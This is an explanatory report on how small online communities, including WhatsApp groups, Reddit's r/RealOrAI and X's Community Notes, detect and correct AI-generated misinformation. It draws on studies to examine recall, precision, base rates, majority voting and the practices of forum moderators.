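# How small online communities detect and correct AI-generated misinformation

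## What group checking is and how its success is measured

In group checking, members of a community verify online content without professional fact-checkers in charge. This happens in family chats on WhatsApp, in forums such as Reddit, and in Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write and rate short corrections to posts. Such communities have long dealt with rumours and recycled photographs, and more recently with AI-generated misinformation, meaning false or misleading images, video, audio or text produced wholly or largely by a generative model. Members often see such content before any professional does.

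### From doubt to visible correction

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026), a study of misleading images and videos on X, reproduces a typical case. A user posted an AI-generated image of a building and gave a location for it. A Community Notes contributor compared the image with satellite imagery, found that the building did not match that location, and wrote a note citing outside sources.

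The case has four steps. The first is noticing, which means doubting the picture. Judging means establishing whether the doubt is right, here with satellite imagery. Correcting means telling other people, which the contributor did by writing the note. The last step is getting the correction seen. The writer cannot control this on X, because a note stays hidden from ordinary users until other contributors' ratings give it Helpful status.

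A group can do well at one step and badly at the next. 404 Media's *Reddit’s ‘Interesting as Fuck’ Community Rules That AI-Generated Video Is Not Interesting* describes a video in which a green parrot appeared to shelter chicks from the rain with its wings. Many commenters immediately called it AI-generated, and some pointed to small visual glitches and unrealistic light and shadow. Noticing, judging and correcting all happened in the comments, but the post still collected 12,000 upvotes before the forum's moderators removed it and locked the thread. Many people presumably enjoyed the video without reading the comments. Removing the post stopped it from spreading further but did not inform people who had already seen it.

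Sometimes people outside a community expose the misinformation. In January 2026, a Reddit post by a supposed whistleblower alleged fraud at an unnamed food delivery app. Hundreds of thousands of users engaged with it and some news outlets gave it credence before several journalists revealed that the poster's supporting evidence was AI-generated (Jones, 2026, *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*). One of those journalists described the case in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. The poster had supplied the evidence to corroborate the original story, and ordinary readers of the thread may never have seen it.

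### Where group checking happens

Closed chat groups are the most private setting. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipients read a message, so outside moderators and fact-checkers cannot see what circulates. Members are typically relatives, friends or political allies, but the groups can be large. Gondwe (2025), in *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections*, studied 47 politically active groups with between 24 and more than 1,000 members, some of them open to anyone with a public invitation link. No one in these groups rules on whether a claim is true, and each member decides whom to believe. Gondwe found that members treated messages from administrators and respected figures as credible whether or not they were accurate.

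A correction in a chat also reaches only the members of that chat. Gondwe traced one deepfake, an AI-made video of Donald Trump endorsing a South African party, from a group of more than 500 people into five others. Three participants who linked the groups spread it. A correction in the first group would have left the copies in the other five unchallenged.

In an open forum, anyone can read the post and its replies, even without joining. The parrot video appeared in a Reddit community with 13 million members, of whom at most a few hundred commented. Commenters can argue and vote, but moderators, who are usually volunteers from the community, decide whether to remove a post or lock a thread.

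Community Notes is much larger. X introduced it in 2021, and contributors around the world have since written millions of notes. It is still relevant to small communities because a small number of volunteers determines the outcome of each note, and relatively few people do most of the writing. Chrysidis and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the most active 10% of contributors produce about 58% of the notes. Contributors can see and rate proposed notes, and once a note reaches Helpful status, everyone who comes across the post can see it too. A bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours notes approved by raters who usually disagree, assigns this status based on the ratings, without a moderator. Meta and other companies run similar systems.

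### AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned media

Only some misleading pictures come from a generative model. Miscaptioned media are authentic images or footage presented with a false time, place or meaning. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, a study of WhatsApp in rural India, Garimella notes that a lot of the content about Gaza was miscaptioned, including real images from the Syrian war. Edited media are authentic pictures that have been altered. An edited image from September 2026 showed a microphone casting a moustache-like shadow on the upper lip of Alice Weidel, leader of the German party AfD. The fact-checking site Lead Stories confirmed the edit in *ALTERED Image Shows Shadow Mustache On AfD Leader Alice Weidel* (2026) by going back to the original 2016 photograph, which has the microphone but no shadow.

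A fully AI-generated picture usually has no original to find. In *FAKE Photo Shows Trump, Xi, Musk, Altman, Bezos And Others Toasting* (2026), Lead Stories searched for the image and found no credible results. This suggests a fake, but a search for an authentic, previously unpublished photograph would also find nothing, and the site based its verdict on online detection tools. Provenance (where a piece of media came from) can still decide such a case if someone finds the first upload. In February 2026, a clip of a car bursting into flames beside a ring of firecrackers spread on X and Instagram. In *Viral ‘new car on fire’ video during firecrackers celebration* (2026), Annie Lab traced it to a creator on the Chinese video app Douyin, who had explicitly labelled it as synthetic before other people shared it as real.

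The remedy therefore depends on the type of misinformation. A real picture with a false caption has no generator glitches or watermark, so even a perfect AI detector would report it as authentic. A group member who runs such a test and announces that the picture is real may strengthen the false claim. To correct the caption, the group needs an earlier copy of the picture with its correct date and place. Miscaptioned media are the larger problem in practice. They make up 60.2% of the images in the collection of noted posts that Chrysidis and colleagues assembled, compared with 16.3% for AI-generated images.

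Some items fall between the types. During India's 2024 election, a WhatsApp tipline, an account to which users forward suspicious content for checking, received more videos with synthetic audio tracks than deepfakes, according to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2024). If the footage in such a video is authentic, inspecting the picture won't show that the audio is synthetic.

### Professional fact-checkers and detectors

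Professional fact-checkers are the usual standard of comparison for group checking. They work for organisations that select claims, investigate them and publish a verdict with the evidence. In *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026), the British organisation Full Fact identified the picture as AI-generated from several visual glitches and from SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google. This careful work produces a small output. The Indian organisation BOOM published 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, or about three a day, according to *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026).

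A detector is software that estimates from the content itself whether a generative model made it. A watermark, by contrast, is a signal that the generator's maker deliberately adds, so it is missing from the output of generators that don't use one. Detectors are fast and can process far more items than people, but they miss some AI-generated items and wrongly flag some human-made ones. They are also no longer clearly separate from group checking. Chrysidis and colleagues found that Community Notes contributors increasingly cite answers from AI assistants such as Grok and ChatGPT as evidence, so contributors' judgements may rest partly on AI output.

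### The measures

Suppose the members of a group look at 200 pictures and decide whether each one is AI-generated. The counts below are invented.

| | Really AI-generated | Really authentic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group says "AI-generated" | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Group says "authentic" | 5 | 171 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of all items examined that are AI-generated, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right, here 15 plus 171 out of 200, or 93%. That is only three percentage points higher than the 90% a group would score by calling every picture authentic and catching no AI-generated ones.

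Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of AI-generated items that the group catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of items the group calls AI-generated that actually are, here 15 out of 24, or 62.5%. The other nine are false positives, authentic pictures that the group wrongly flagged. Nine out of 180 authentic pictures is a false positive rate of only 5%, yet more than a third of the group's accusations are wrong, and that proportion would be higher if AI-generated pictures were rarer. Each false positive may mean that the group has accused a photographer or an eyewitness of faking.

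While these four measures describe how well a group judges posts, coverage measures the result, as the share of misleading posts that receive a visible correction. Suppose 40 of the 200 pictures are misleading, 12 of them AI-generated and 28 miscaptioned. (The other eight AI-generated pictures are harmless, perhaps openly labelled art.) If members write corrections for 16 of the misleading posts and readers see 10 of those corrections, coverage is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Because the 28 miscaptioned pictures are in the "really authentic" column of the table, a group that only identified AI-generated pictures, even perfectly, could reach a coverage of at most 12 out of 40, or 30%.

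Delay is the time between a post and its correction, and it depends on what counts as the correction. Chrysidis and colleagues measure the median time until somebody writes the first note, but readers wait longer to see a note because it must first be rated. Measuring delay in hours also doesn't show how many views a post got before it was corrected. If a post gets 8,000 of its 10,000 views before the correction appears, four-fifths of its views came without the correction, whether that took a day or twenty minutes.

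These measures are easy to calculate when the true status of each item is known, but outside a laboratory it mostly isn't. Recall is the hardest to obtain because it requires a count of the AI-generated items that everybody missed. Data from Community Notes cannot supply this count, since a post enters the data only when a contributor has written a note about it. The labels showing which posts are AI-generated also depend on the notes. Chrysidis and colleagues sorted posts into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated using keywords in the notes and an AI model that read the note alongside the post. When they checked a sample by hand, the labels for AI-generated content agreed with their own in 91% of cases for images and 87% for videos. This is good evidence that the sorting works, but much weaker evidence that the notes were right.

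### How common AI-generated content is in private groups

Outsiders cannot read private groups, so researchers depend on members to give them access. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard built their Indian dataset. Participants gave informed consent and chose which groups they were comfortable sharing data from. The researchers then used hashing, which reduces each item to a short code, to recognise copies of the same message even after cropping or re-encoding.

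The best-known count of AI-generated content in viral WhatsApp messages is Garimella and Chauchard's, published in *Nature* in 2024 and based on 1,858 messages. According to Garimella's draft on the same study, which puts the sample at slightly more than 2,000 items, about 400 users donated data from over 1,000 groups. The study selected items that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023 from more than a million pieces of content. Manual examination of each item found fewer than a dozen made with generative AI, or about half of one percent. These included pictures of a supposed new train station in Ayodhya and an image of the Israeli military in Gaza, but also inspirational videos that did not deceive anyone. Garimella gave a similar figure during the 2024 election, telling the Thomson Reuters Foundation in *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election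 lies in India* that "maybe 1%" of the content seen was AI-generated.

These figures are out of date, since they predate the image and video generators of 2025 and 2026. They also come from a convenience sample in one region, and may have been an undercount even at the time. The study found no AI-generated text, which Garimella acknowledges could be either because there was none or because such text is hard to recognise.

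Newer evidence from inside private groups is less quantitative. Gondwe's 22,384 messages, collected between February and June 2024, show that particular deepfakes travelled widely in South African political groups, and Gondwe describes the groups as "saturated" with AI-generated content. However, Gondwe does not report what share of the messages was AI-generated and chose the groups because they were politically active, so these findings do not contradict the Indian figure.

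Fact-checkers' records suggest a steep rise in AI-generated misinformation. Chowdhury reports that 219 of BOOM's 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, or 20.5%, concerned AI-generated content, up from 8.35%. The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa found that AI-made fake content more than tripled from 2024 to 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). Both organisations count only content they noticed and thought worth checking, so their figures are a poor guide to what an average family chat contains.

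Public platforms are easier to sample than private groups, and their figures vary widely with place and date. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites crowdsourced data that put AI-generated visuals at under 0.5% of image posts on Reddit through late 2023. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) reports that 12.33% of images in posts on X about the 2024 US election were AI-generated. For text on the open web, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) puts the share at about one in four crawlable pages in August 2026. The share in private groups has probably also risen well above its 2024 level of 1%, but these figures don't show by how much.

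Repeating the WhatsApp count with a detector instead of human annotators will introduce the opposite error, because detectors flag some human-written text as AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* compares its estimate with the raw share of pages a detector flagged. For the period before commercial language models, when there was little AI-generated text to find, the raw share is substantially higher, partly because it includes false positives. Detectors also miss some AI-generated items, so *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) presents its results as measurements of "detectable" AI content only.

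## How a forum decides whether an image or video is AI-generated

In November 2025, several Reddit threads argued over a video in which someone opens a glass door and the tabby behind it puts a paw on a ginger cat's head. PetaPixel's *Is This Adorable Video of Two Cats AI-Generated?* (2025) reports that most commenters concluded it was AI-generated. Nobody had conclusive proof, and the verdict was in effect a majority vote among people who had all watched the same short clip. One commenter pointed to the reflection in the glass and to fur that went fuzzy as the paw moved, but low resolution and heavy compression can cause similar flaws in authentic footage.

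Whether such a vote is more reliable than one person's opinion depends on how accurate the voters are and whether they make the same mistakes.

### How well people judge alone

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports about 287,000 judgements that 12,500 players made in an online game during one week of August 2024. Each player saw 15 images, one at a time, and labelled them real or AI-generated. The game drew the images at random from about 350 real photographs and 700 images from generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. Players were right 62% of the time. They recognised 63% of the AI-generated images, which implies that they recognised roughly 60% of the real ones.

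Only three images had a success rate below 20%, and all three were real photographs from the US national archives. The lowest rate, 12.6%, was for a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan in unusual light, with a helicopter's rotor blades frozen by a fast shutter. Players also did badly on inpainted pictures, which are real photographs with one element replaced by an AI-generated one. They judged pictures of people more accurately than pictures of landscapes.

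Other experiments give quite different figures, mostly because the researchers chose different pictures. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 deliberately difficult images, and participants were right 54% of the time. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that untrained people are close to chance on high-quality fake faces. But Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) describes a Northwestern University experiment in which more than 50,000 participants correctly identified 76% of AI-generated images and 74% of real photographs. Their accuracy on the AI-generated images rose from 72% after one second of viewing to 80% after ten.

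### What a majority can add

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem applies to a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes competence, meaning that every member has the same probability *p* of being right, with *p* greater than one half. It also assumes independence, meaning that learning that one member is right does not change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's probability of being right rises toward 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties).

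In a group of 11, the majority is right when at least six members are. If each member is right with probability *p*, the probability that exactly *k* members are right is C(11, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*), where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from the 11. Adding these probabilities for *k* = 6 to 11 gives the probability that the majority is right. If each member is right 62% of the time, like the players in the online game, the majority is right about 80% of the time. With 101 such members, it would be right about 99% of the time.

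By the same arithmetic, adding members makes a group's majority verdict less accurate when members are more often wrong than right. If each member is right 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 37% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 16%.

Independent judgment matters just as much. If the first of 11 commenters is right 62% of the time and the other ten always agree, the vote is always 11 to 0 but is still right only 62% of the time. Forum comments are public, so later commenters can easily copy earlier ones.

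### Errors that members share

Even if forum members could not copy one another, their votes would not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes also become correlated through common causes, such as shared misleading evidence or background beliefs. If one member falls for a misleading clue, others who see it probably will too.

A freeze-frame from a March 2026 video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu seemed to show a hand with six fingers, a well-known flaw of older image generators. Some people concluded that the video was AI-generated and that Netanyahu was dead. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that one X post making the six-finger argument drew nearly five million views. The video was authentic. *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand* (Thompson, 2026) draws on the full recording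 from Israel's Government Press Office, which shows five fingers on each hand, and attributes the apparent sixth to a shadow on the palm. Many viewers could have seen six fingers in the freeze-frame without consulting anyone, so their agreement added little to what the first viewer had noticed.

When members share a bias, a majority vote can be less accurate than their average accuracy suggests. Suppose half the pictures a group sees are AI-generated, and each member is right about 79% of those but only 45% of the real ones, because real pictures often look suspicious to them. Each member is then right 62% of the time overall. Eleven such members, voting independently on each picture, would be right on about 98% of the AI-generated pictures and 37% of the real ones, or about 68% overall, well below the 80% in the simple case. A very large group would get almost every AI-generated picture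 right and almost every real one wrong, so its overall accuracy would be close to 50%, below a single member's 62%.

Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, observed the same effect with the bias reversed. They took 96 videos, half from each of two research collections, and collected ten separate judgements of each video from paid participants, nearly all in the United States. A quarter of the videos were authentic, and the rest had manipulated sound, pictures or both.

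The majority vote of ten participants was more accurate than individual judgements on authentic videos (91.7% against 77.5%) but less accurate on manipulated videos from one collection (27.8% against 45.3%). Across that whole collection, including authentic videos, the majority was right on 43.8% of videos, while individual judgements were right about 53% of the time. The majority did worse partly because the scoring rule counted a five-five tie as "authentic", and partly because most participants missed the same manipulations, even though they had not discussed the videos.

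Discussion can improve votes even when it makes them less independent. If one member knows where a photograph was taken and says so, everyone can judge it better. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, describe earlier research with people in which small groups each discussed a question and agreed on an estimate. The average of these group estimates was more accurate than the average of individual estimates made without discussion. In their own experiments, they found a similar gain when language models deliberated. But averaging across separate groups lets one group's mistake offset another's, whereas a forum thread has only one discussion, which everyone can read.

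### A forum that keeps score

Forums rarely learn whether their verdicts were right. An exception is r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members judge whether images, videos and audio clips are AI-generated. For *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) collected 7,945 of its posts and 288,277 comments from August 2022 to April 2026. The forum had little activity until it introduced a moderation bot on 13 May 2025, and the analysis covers only the period since then. Many of the posted items were probably never used to mislead anyone.

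The forum has twelve rules. Submitters must label each post Help if they want to know whether the item is real, or Guess if they already know and want to test the others. Anyone who calls an item AI-generated must explain why. Other rules exclude memes, abstract art and low-effort posts, so that every item could plausibly be either real or AI-generated.

In a Guess post, nobody may reveal the answer in the comments. Members discuss the item for 12 hours. The bot then publishes a score summarising their opinion, from 0 (everyone thinks the item is real) to 1 (everyone thinks it is AI-generated). It also privately asks the submitter for the answer and publishes the reply.

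Elmas treated the submitters' answers as correct and counted a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "AI-generated". Of 898 Guess posts, 329 (37%) had an answer, and 285 of those had enough comments for a score. Submitters often have good grounds for their answers because they took the photograph or generated the image themselves, but the labels still depend on what they report.

### How often the forum was right

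The community was right on 72.3% of the 285 posts, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The accuracy figures below for each type of media are calculated from Elmas's published counts, recall and precision.

| Type of media | AI-generated / real posts | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 74 / 105 | 72% | 78.4% | 63.0% | 34 | 16 |
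| Video | 21 / 23 | 75% | 85.7% | 69.2% | 8 | 3 |
| Digital art | 15 / 23 | 76% | 73.3% | 68.8% | 5 | 4 |
| No media label | 9 / 15 | 63% | 88.9% | 50.0% | 8 | 1 |
| All | 119 / 166 | 72.3% | 79.8% | 63.3% | 55 | 24 |

The forum caught about four in five AI-generated items, missing 24 of 119. It also flagged 55 of the 166 real items, a false positive rate of 33%, and these mistakes made up more than a third of its accusations. Most of the false positives were photographs, mainly because most of the posts were photographs. The other categories are too small to rank, since judging two more videos correctly would have moved video ahead of digital art.

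Participants in Soprano and colleagues' study had the opposite bias. They seldom flagged authentic videos and missed many manipulated ones. The setting probably explains some of the difference. People who visit a forum about AI fakes expect to find them, and a submitter who wants to stump the others has good reason to pick a real photograph that looks artificial.

The score contains more information than the yes-or-no verdict. In a random pair of one AI-generated post and one real post, the AI-generated post has the higher score about 80% of the time. A moderator who wanted fewer false positives could therefore act only on scores well above 0.5, but would miss more AI-generated posts.

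### What members look at

Elmas studied how members reach their verdicts by selecting comments that state a verdict and introduce a reason with a word such as "because" or "since". Language models removed off-topic comments and sorted the remaining 10,745 by the kind of reason given. A comment could give more than one kind. The models were checked against 150 comments that two people had labelled.

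| Kind of reason | Share of comments | Share of these concluding "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual detail, such as hands, shadows or texture | 70.5% | 58.5% |
| Plausibility of the scene or the motive for making it | 20.7% | 57.2% |
| Consistency between frames or images | 10.4% | 48.3% |
| Knowledge of AI tools and their typical mistakes | 8.1% | 37.8% |
| Personal expertise in the subject shown | 4.4% | 34.9% |
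| Provenance check, such as a reverse image search | 3.9% | 31.7% |

Commenters concluded that the item was AI-generated in 53.1% of all comments. They did so somewhat more often when they cited a perceptual detail, especially a voice (74.3%) or a body part (66.3%). Some took garbled text in the picture as a sign of AI, while others took legible text as a sign of authenticity.

People who knew something about the subject, or had looked for the source, mostly argued that the item was real. Elmas infers that they were correcting other members' false positives, which is plausible because the forum makes so many. The percentages don't prove this, because they measure what commenters concluded, not whether they were right. The study doesn't report how accurate each kind of reason was, so the case for provenance checks rests on how they work.

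A detail that looks wrong is weak evidence that an image or video is AI-generated, because authentic media can contain it too. Compression blurs fur, and an awkward camera angle can seem to add a finger. As generators improve, these details also become less useful. An older copy of a photograph, or an account from the person who took it, is useful regardless of how good the latest generator is. Finding such evidence takes more effort than commenting that the hands look wrong, which may be one reason so few commenters do it.

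### How one source settles a thread

Since February 2026, the bot has also published a short summary of the arguments in each thread, written by a language model. Provenance evidence appears in 20.6% of the 821 summaries that Elmas analysed, more than five times the share of individual comments that contain it. Elmas concludes that discussion makes rare but decisive evidence more prominent and filters out weaker arguments.

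Some of this increase is expected because each thread contains several comments. If 3.9% of comments contain a provenance check and a thread has six reasoned comments, the chance that at least one contains a check is about 21%. By the same calculation, nearly every thread would contain a perceptual detail, but only 68.8% of the summaries mention one. The summaries therefore favour provenance checks over perceptual details. This could be due to the language model that writes the summaries or to the members, and Elmas's data cannot separate the two.

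One person can settle an argument about an image by finding its source. Twenty people can disagree indefinitely about whether a shadow looks natural, but once one of them posts a link to the same photograph in a newspaper from 2015, the others can compare the pictures themselves instead of judging whose eyesight to trust.

A provenance check can also show that an item is AI-generated. In June 2025, many commenters on a video circulating on Threads, Facebook and TikTok asked whether it was real. Annie Lab (2025) found the logo of Google's video generator Veo in the corner but did not rely on it, because anyone can add a logo to an authentic video. A reverse image search then returned Google's label "Made with Google AI", which confirmed the video's origin.

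A wrong source can settle a thread just as quickly. During the Netanyahu episode, X's AI chatbot, Grok, wrongly confirmed to users that the authentic video was AI-generated, citing the six fingers as evidence, according to BOOM. The answer looked like a second source but repeated the first mistake. On a forum, someone could post a link to an altered copy or to a page with the wrong date. Members who open the link and compare dates may notice. If they simply accept that somebody has found the source, the whole thread adopts the mistake. Elmas raises this danger but did not measure how often it happens.

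### Whether more commenters help

Elmas also tested whether a simple majority of the reasoned comments becomes more accurate as their number grows.

| Reasoned comments per post | Posts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 65% |
| 2, in agreement | 26 | 65% |
| 3 | 20 | 45% |
| 4 or more | 27 | 85% |

Verdicts were correct for nine of 20 posts with three comments (45%) and 23 of 27 posts with four or more (85%). These samples are small, so the apparent threshold at four is uncertain. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 66% for posts with three comments, and from about 67% to 94% for those with four or more.

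The two sets of posts also differ. Elmas's figures imply that 14 of the 20 posts with three comments were real, compared with 13 of the 27 with four or more. Because the forum's members tend to suspect AI, a set with more real items will produce more errors. Nine of the 11 errors at three comments were real posts that a majority called AI-generated, which is expected when two biased commenters can outvote a third. Posts that attracted many explanations may also have been easier to judge because they had flaws that several people could point to. The larger groups were probably better at judging posts, but the data don't show how many commenters a forum needs.

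### Growing suspicion

Over the year, members became more inclined to call posts AI-generated. The average score rose by 1.58 percentage points a month for AI-generated posts and by 1.28 points for real ones, although the second trend could be due to chance. In three of the later months, the average real post scored between 46% and 51%, so the community was about evenly split on whether real posts were AI-generated.

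As the forum grew more suspicious, the odds that it would call a real item AI-generated rose by about 16% a month, a trend that is unlikely to be due to chance. It also seemed to catch a larger share of the AI-generated items, with a similar rate of increase, although the evidence for that trend is slightly weaker. The extra errors and catches roughly cancelled out. Elmas's introduction refers to declining accuracy, but the results show no statistically significant decline.

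Forum members caught more AI-generated media but also mistook more real photographs for AI-generated ones, without becoming better at telling the two apart. Anyone who followed only the forum's overall accuracy would have missed this change. The cause is unclear. Members may have become more suspicious as they saw more AI-generated media elsewhere, generators may have become more realistic, or submitters may have started choosing trickier real photographs.

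### The same forum with fewer fakes

On r/RealOrAI, 42% of the items with known answers were AI-generated. In most places the share is lower, so an accusation that something is AI-generated is much less likely to be right, even if the members are just as skilled.

If 50 of 1,000 items (5%) are AI-generated, the forum's recall of 79.8% means it catches about 40 of them. With its 33% false positive rate, it also flags about 315 of the 950 real items, so only about 11% of its roughly 355 accusations are correct. The same calculation for other base rates gives the following.

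| Base rate | AI-generated items caught, per 1,000 | Real items flagged, per 1,000 | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 328 | 2% |
| 5% | 40 | 315 | 11% |
| 20% | 160 | 265 | 38% |
| 42%, as on the forum | 333 | 193 | 63% |

The 1% row assumes a share of AI-generated content close to Garimella's 2024 estimate for viral WhatsApp messages. At that base rate, a group as suspicious as r/RealOrAI would label about 40 real items as AI-generated for every AI-generated item it caught, harming the people who made the real ones.

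At a base rate of 5%, the group's verdict raises the probability that an item is AI-generated from 5% to 11%. That justifies looking for the source, but it is a poor reason to accuse anyone. For half the accusations to be right, the group would have to reduce its false positive rate from 33% to about 4% while still catching as many AI-generated items.

The calculation is too pessimistic for an ordinary group for two reasons. Members examine only the pictures that look odd, and the share of AI-generated items among those is presumably higher than in the whole feed. Also, if submitters to r/RealOrAI choose real photographs that look artificial, the forum's false positive rate is higher than it would be for holiday snaps and news pictures. The size of both effects is unknown, so the 11% figure is best read as an illustration of the problem with a low base rate, not as a prediction for any particular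 group.

### Was the forum better than one person?

Elmas compares the forum's 72.3% accuracy with the 62% that Roca and colleagues measured among players of an online game, and suggests that a self-selected community with room for discussion does better than people guessing alone. Different mixes of real and AI-generated content weaken this comparison. About two-thirds of the images in the game were AI-generated, so answering "AI" every time would have scored about 68%, more than the players did. On the forum, answering "real" every time would have scored 58%.

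Averaging the success rates on AI-generated and real items removes the effect of their proportions. The average is about 61% for the game's players, 73% for the forum, and 75% for participants in the Northwestern experiment, who worked alone without discussion. The three studies used different pictures, and these differences are large enough to hide any benefit of discussion.

Within the forum, individual reasoned comments were right 66% of the time. The community score, which takes in the whole thread, was right on 72% of the 157 posts that had both reasoned comments and a score. A majority vote among only the reasoned comments on those posts was right 64% of the time, so pooling them did not improve accuracy. The community score's six-point advantage over individual comments is approximate, because the 66% figure gives more weight to threads with more reasoned comments.

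The jury theorem predicts a far bigger gain. If eleven members judged independently and were each right 66% of the time, their majority would be right about 87% of the time. Posts in the dataset drew an average of 36 comments, though that count includes replies and jokes. The forum's accuracy of 72% is much closer to that of a single commenter, so its members evidently make many of the same errors, whether because they copy one another or because the same pictures mislead them.

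### How far the results carry

All of Elmas's evidence comes from one forum, whose members chose to spend their time looking for AI-generated media. A family chat or local news forum has fewer such enthusiasts, but its members usually know more about the people and places shown. They might miss more technical flaws but immediately recognise a real photograph of their own high street.

Submitters responded on 37% of Guess posts, and the community's accuracy on the other 63% is unknown. This could bias the accuracy figure in either direction. Submitters who were sure of the answer probably replied more often than others, and perhaps those who had fooled the forum did too.

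The rules partly explain the low rate of provenance checks. The ban on spoilers discourages members from linking to the original, since the link would usually reveal the answer to a Guess post, and some members may regard searching as cheating. Elmas therefore treats 3.9% as a lower bound on what members could do. A group that encouraged reverse image searches might have fewer false positives than r/RealOrAI.

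Herding, in which later commenters follow earlier ones, has also not been measured. Elmas plans to compare the first comment in each thread with later ones, which would show how much of the apparent consensus comes from independent judgements.

The accuracy figures also exclude Help posts, where the submitter doesn't know whether the item is real. Elmas tried to establish the truth for these from watermarks and sources that commenters had found, but abandoned the attempt. The same comments would have determined both the forum's verdict and the answer used to grade it, and only the easier cases would have qualified. The forum's accuracy on Help posts is unknown, even though they most closely match the situation of someone who has just received a suspicious video.

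## How forum moderators and Wikipedia editors handle suspected AI content

Members of r/RealOrAI could settle an argument about a photograph by finding an earlier copy. This rarely works for text. A chatbot that writes a story about a dishonest employer produces new sentences, so searching for them finds nothing, as it would for a new story written by a person. An image can also carry a watermark or metadata about its origin, but someone who copies a paragraph from a chatbot often passes on only the words.

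Writing style is weak evidence that a text is AI-generated. Language models learned to write from people, including Wikipedia's volunteer editors, as the editors point out in a passage reproduced in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025). Some people naturally write in a way that detectors mistake for AI. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an OpenAI detector flagged posts from autism forums on Reddit more often than posts from other forums. However, OpenAI built that detector for GPT-2, a much older model, and the researchers presumed that the posters on the autism forums were autistic, so the result is weak evidence of how large the bias is in newer detectors or in human readers.

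Checking a text's style can at best reveal whether AI wrote it, not whether it is true. One Reddit moderator gave the example of a historian who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it. The English wording is AI-generated, but the history may be accurate. People can also invent facts and references without AI. Checking the facts can reveal falsehoods regardless of who or what wrote the text.

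### What Reddit moderators look for

The historian example comes from *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023; final version 2025). The researchers interviewed 15 volunteer moderators in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. Together, the moderators ran more than 100 subreddits (Reddit's individual forums), the largest with over 32 million members. The researchers deliberately recruited from forums that restricted AI content, so the interviews show how concerned moderators worked but can't be used to estimate how common that concern was.

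Twelve of the 15 moderators looked for patterns in the post itself, such as repetitive, heavily hedged answers that missed the question. Lloyd and colleagues don't list the exact phrases, to avoid helping people evade detection. Four moderators compared posts with their forum's usual style. On r/AskHistorians, where members answer history questions at length, chatbot answers were more formal than the style regular contributors share, though a newcomer's answers might not match that style either.

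Six moderators looked at the account behind the post. A new account with little history is suspicious, and so is one that posts very frequently, since spammers use automated accounts to build up reputation points quickly. But these signs indicate automation more than AI. Before ChatGPT existed, moderators used them to catch bots that copied and pasted other people's comments.

Comparing a suspicious post with the account's earlier writing is more useful than judging its style alone. A moderator of r/changemyview, a debating forum, said that suspicious posts often read very differently from the same user's replies to other people. The comparison is also fairer, because someone who always writes formally will not stand out. It fails when the account is new or the user has always relied on a chatbot, and it cannot show whether the post is true.

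Four moderators started from factual errors instead. A moderator of r/museum, a forum for sharing art, said that a previously unheard-of French academic painter from the 16th century would raise suspicion. The moderator would then be inferring AI use from a probable falsehood, so the post may deserve removal even if AI didn't produce it. Looking up citations works the same way. This matters on r/AskHistorians, where AI answers often included fake citations that made them look well researched.

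Six moderators pasted suspicious posts into detectors, although they knew the tools were unreliable. One from r/WritingPrompts, a fiction-writing forum, had tried a detector that labelled every poem as AI-generated. The r/changemyview moderator always tried to talk to the user instead of relying on detectors. The user may then admit to using AI, which is about the best evidence of authorship available, although a denial proves little.

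### Workload and missed cases

Three moderators said AI content had added to their work. Posting a chatbot's answer takes seconds, while a moderator has to read all of it and perhaps check its claims. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where members explain things in simple terms, said the team might watch an account for a while before banning it, to avoid punishing an innocent person. Seven moderators shared the work with ordinary members, who reported suspicious posts. This meant more people were looking for AI content, but it also risked more false accusations.

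A moderator of r/news said the team removed the obvious cases and that "there has to be a lot that we're missing". The share of AI content that moderators catch is unknown because the interviews cannot measure it.

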